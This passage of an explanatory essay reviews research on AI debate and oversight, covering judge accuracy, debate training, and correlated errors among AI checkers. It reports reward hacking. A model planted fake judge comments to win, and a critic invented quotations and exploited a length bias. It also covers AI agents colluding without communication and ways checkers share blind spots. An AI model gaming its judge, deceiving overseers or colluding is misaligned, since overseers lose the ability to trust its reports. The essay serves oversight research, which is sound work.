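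Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (51% before and 49% after). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that chance could explain. The AI judges had less to gain because they already knew most of the answers. But even when the researchers gave AI judges artificial prior beliefs, they found no improvement comparable to people's in most settings.

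Even the human result is modest, since 58% is only a little above guessing. People who had read a debate also did slightly better on another question about the same topic (58%, up from 51%), but that increase could easily be due to chance.

### Training the debaters

In the experiments described so far, the debaters followed instructions and nobody rewarded them for winning. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. Training would test the judge much harder, because it reinforces any trick that wins the judge over.

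In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate about stories that the judge couldn't read. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only method they tried in which judges became significantly more accurate as the models grew more skilled. They also trained the judge, because an AI judge in earlier work had believed a single adviser about 90% of the time.

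The strongest evidence so far comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems similar to those in a selective American school competition. In the basic version, Alice wrote a solution and a weaker AI judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, Bob first wrote a short critique arguing that Alice was wrong. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The same model played Alice and Bob, so training changed both. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results.

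Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy did not fall.

| Reward based on | Alice's best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
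| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain in best accuracy is small, though it closes 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the correct answers. The stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks. A method whose results collapse after the peak is therefore dangerous even if the peak is high.

Bob also learned bad habits. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but his reward depended on Alice losing. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and he behaved the same way whether his instructions told him to be honest or to attack. Madison similarly expected that written limits alone would not restrain officials, and he dismissed such limits as "parchment barriers".

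In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this in their experiment, but they leave a critic little room to explain a subtle error.

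With a weaker judge, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to its level under the normal judge. So an extra round can help, at least when the judge is weak and the debaters are training to win. In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues also saw accuracy rise while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

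It's unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, favouring solutions this way lowered accuracy, and adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Favouring the most effective critiques as well made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found in early trials that a fixed critic was no better than no critic. Both results may hold, because a fixed critic could work well until Alice has trained enough to learn how to get past it. Arcadia Alignment's main results rest on only 28 questions.

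All these tasks have known answers, but developers most need help with work that doesn't, such as open-ended research. Kenton and colleagues warn that an AI judge may find it much harder in such work to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings on code and logic apply to it. If a critic has to be better than the judge at recognising mistakes in this work too, debate will help only where the critic can tell good research from bad.

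### When two checkers miss the same flaw

A second checker is only useful for catching what the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5 (0 means independent, and 1 means that they always miss the same flaws), both will miss 5.5%:

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055.

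Out of 1,000 flaws, one checker lets 100 through, and two independent checkers let 10 through. The correlated pair lets 55 through, so its second checker catches only 45 of the 100 flaws that the first one missed.

One way to picture a correlation of 0.5 is that the two checkers act as one on half of the flaws and independently on the rest. If further checkers behave the same way, a third reduces the share of flaws that they all miss only from 5.5% to 5.05%, and adding more can't bring it below 5%. Testing each checker separately won't reveal the problem, because each still misses 10%.

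Nor does a high rate of agreement show much, because accurate checkers agree most of the time anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two independent checkers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of cases, since both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. The correlated pair in the example agree on 91%, so their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that models assign to each answer instead of just their first choices.

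Goel and colleagues had nine AI models mark other models' answers to difficult questions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked a much smaller Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B correct on 67%, although Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Leading models' wrong answers also became more similar as the models grew more capable. If this continues, using better models as checkers will reduce the number of errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that no checker catches.

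Later studies found that AI models share errors, but their results differ on how much a model's developer matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for more accurate models and for models with the same developer or underlying architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, among AI judges that choose the better of two responses, those from different companies shared errors about as much as those from the same company.

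The two studies used different tasks and models, so both could be right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) is closer to the more pessimistic result. It compares how language models and "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, grade work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even though the two kinds of judge work differently.

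Models can share errors for reasons other than shared training. Some questions are hard for everyone, and some wrong answers are so close to the right one that any competent model might choose them. The human graders who supply the "right" answer can also disagree with each other or follow unwritten conventions, in which case several AI judges may all reach a different answer for the same good reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists several such explanations and concludes that its data can't distinguish between them.

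AI judges can also be biased towards their own output, as Goel and colleagues note, citing two earlier studies. This bias may largely cancel out in a debate between two copies of one model, since it would favour both sides. The bias is more worrying when an AI judge chooses between an AI system's answer and a person's objection.

### Staying silent and failing to see

A legislator who doesn't object to an abuse by a president of the same party may recognise the abuse and keep quiet because exposing it would hurt the party, or may sincerely believe that the president has done nothing wrong. Krishnarajan's survey experiments suggest that many voters are sincere in this way. The abuse goes unchecked in both cases, but a reward for speaking up works only on legislators who recognise the abuse.

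AI debaters can fail in the same two ways. Suppose Alice's solution contains an error. If Bob has noticed it but gains from Alice's success, he may say nothing. A zero-sum reward removes that motive. But if Alice and Bob both believe the same false formula, Bob has no reason to suspect it, whatever the reward for finding errors. Raising the reward might make things worse, since a critic who can't find the real error may invent another, as Bob did with the weaker judge.

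AI systems can learn to collude without anyone telling them to. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which competing sellers learned by trial and error to keep prices high without communicating. Each seller did better as long as the others also kept their prices high. In a similar simulation by Chica and colleagues, a penalty for charging more than the market average reduced collusion, and a large penalty almost eliminated it.

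Idowu and colleagues also suggest borrowing from competition law, which often spares the first cartel member to confess from a fine. MAN, a truck manufacturer, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission. An AI system could likewise earn a reward for reporting that it and another system had been lenient with each other. Like the zero-sum reward, this works only when a system can detect that it has something to report.

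Developers can sometimes find out whether a checker misses errors or sees them and says nothing by rewarding it directly for being right. When Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on the correct answers in 2026, he learned to tell Alice's right solutions from her wrong ones accurately, so he could recognise many of the errors. But when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change, or too erratic, for Bob to learn much from them. This is a third way for a check to fail: the checker sees the problem and reports it, but nobody acts on the report, much as happened to Pennsylvania's Council of Censors.

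The test isn't conclusive, because training on correct answers can remove a blind spot as well as show that there wasn't one. The test also requires correct answers, which developers won't have for the work that worries them most.

Models can share a blind spot only partly. In the 2026 experiment, Alice and Bob were the same model, yet Bob's critiques still kept Alice's accuracy from collapsing. A model that is looking for mistakes can notice some that it would have made itself, just as a writer catches slips when rereading a draft. Copies of a model can therefore be useful checkers, though probably not for errors that the model makes every time.

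### Making checkers different

Using models from different developers helps reduce shared errors according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, but hardly at all according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found the same pattern of shared errors in decision models from two companies. Having different developers is therefore weak evidence that models are independent. Mixing developers also has a drawback for debate, because the models may not be equally strong.

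The case for using different training data is more indirect. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones in 12 pairs, and the strong models improved more on tasks where the two models differed more. This shows that differences between models are valuable, but not that changing the training data will create them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found similar levels of shared error in 73 collections of judges that varied in prompts, model families, developers and the random starting points of training. Small changes of this kind don't seem to be enough. Training the debaters on truly separate material might be, but it would be expensive, and even keeping two separately trained copies of one model doubles the memory needed for training.

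Giving the checkers different information may be easier than making them think differently. Debate produced its clearest gains in the hidden-story experiments, where the debaters had facts that the judge lacked. By the same reasoning, a critic that can run a program or search an archive may find errors that an identical model without those tools would miss.

Developers can also keep the checkers they have and give less weight to agreement among them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes CorrFilter, a method that discounts agreement among judges that tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges share most of their errors, their three votes count for little more than one. This makes the developer's confidence more realistic, but it doesn't find the flaws that all three missed.

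Humans have been the most accurate judges of debates. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, neither the human nor the AI judges had seen the story being debated, but the humans were 12 percentage points more accurate after reading a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, combining several people's votes, with some weighted more than others, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. No method of combining AI judges' votes changed accuracy significantly, even with more judges.

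When the judges on an AI panel were all alike and discussed the question, those in the minority changed their answer more often if they were right than if they were wrong. On mixed panels, minority judges changed their answer more often if they were wrong. This is some evidence for using different models, though no mixed panel was significantly more accurate overall.

However, people are slow and expensive. The judging in Khan and colleagues' study took more than a thousand hours, and a single training run can require far more verdicts than people could provide. Human judges would probably have to leave most decisions to a model and check a sample, as the engineers in Gujarat did with auditors' readings. People also have misconceptions in common, and AI models have probably absorbed some of these from human writing. A developer can measure how much people's errors overlap with a model's by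 giving both the same work with known errors in it, but the overlap could be quite different for errors that nobody has found yet.
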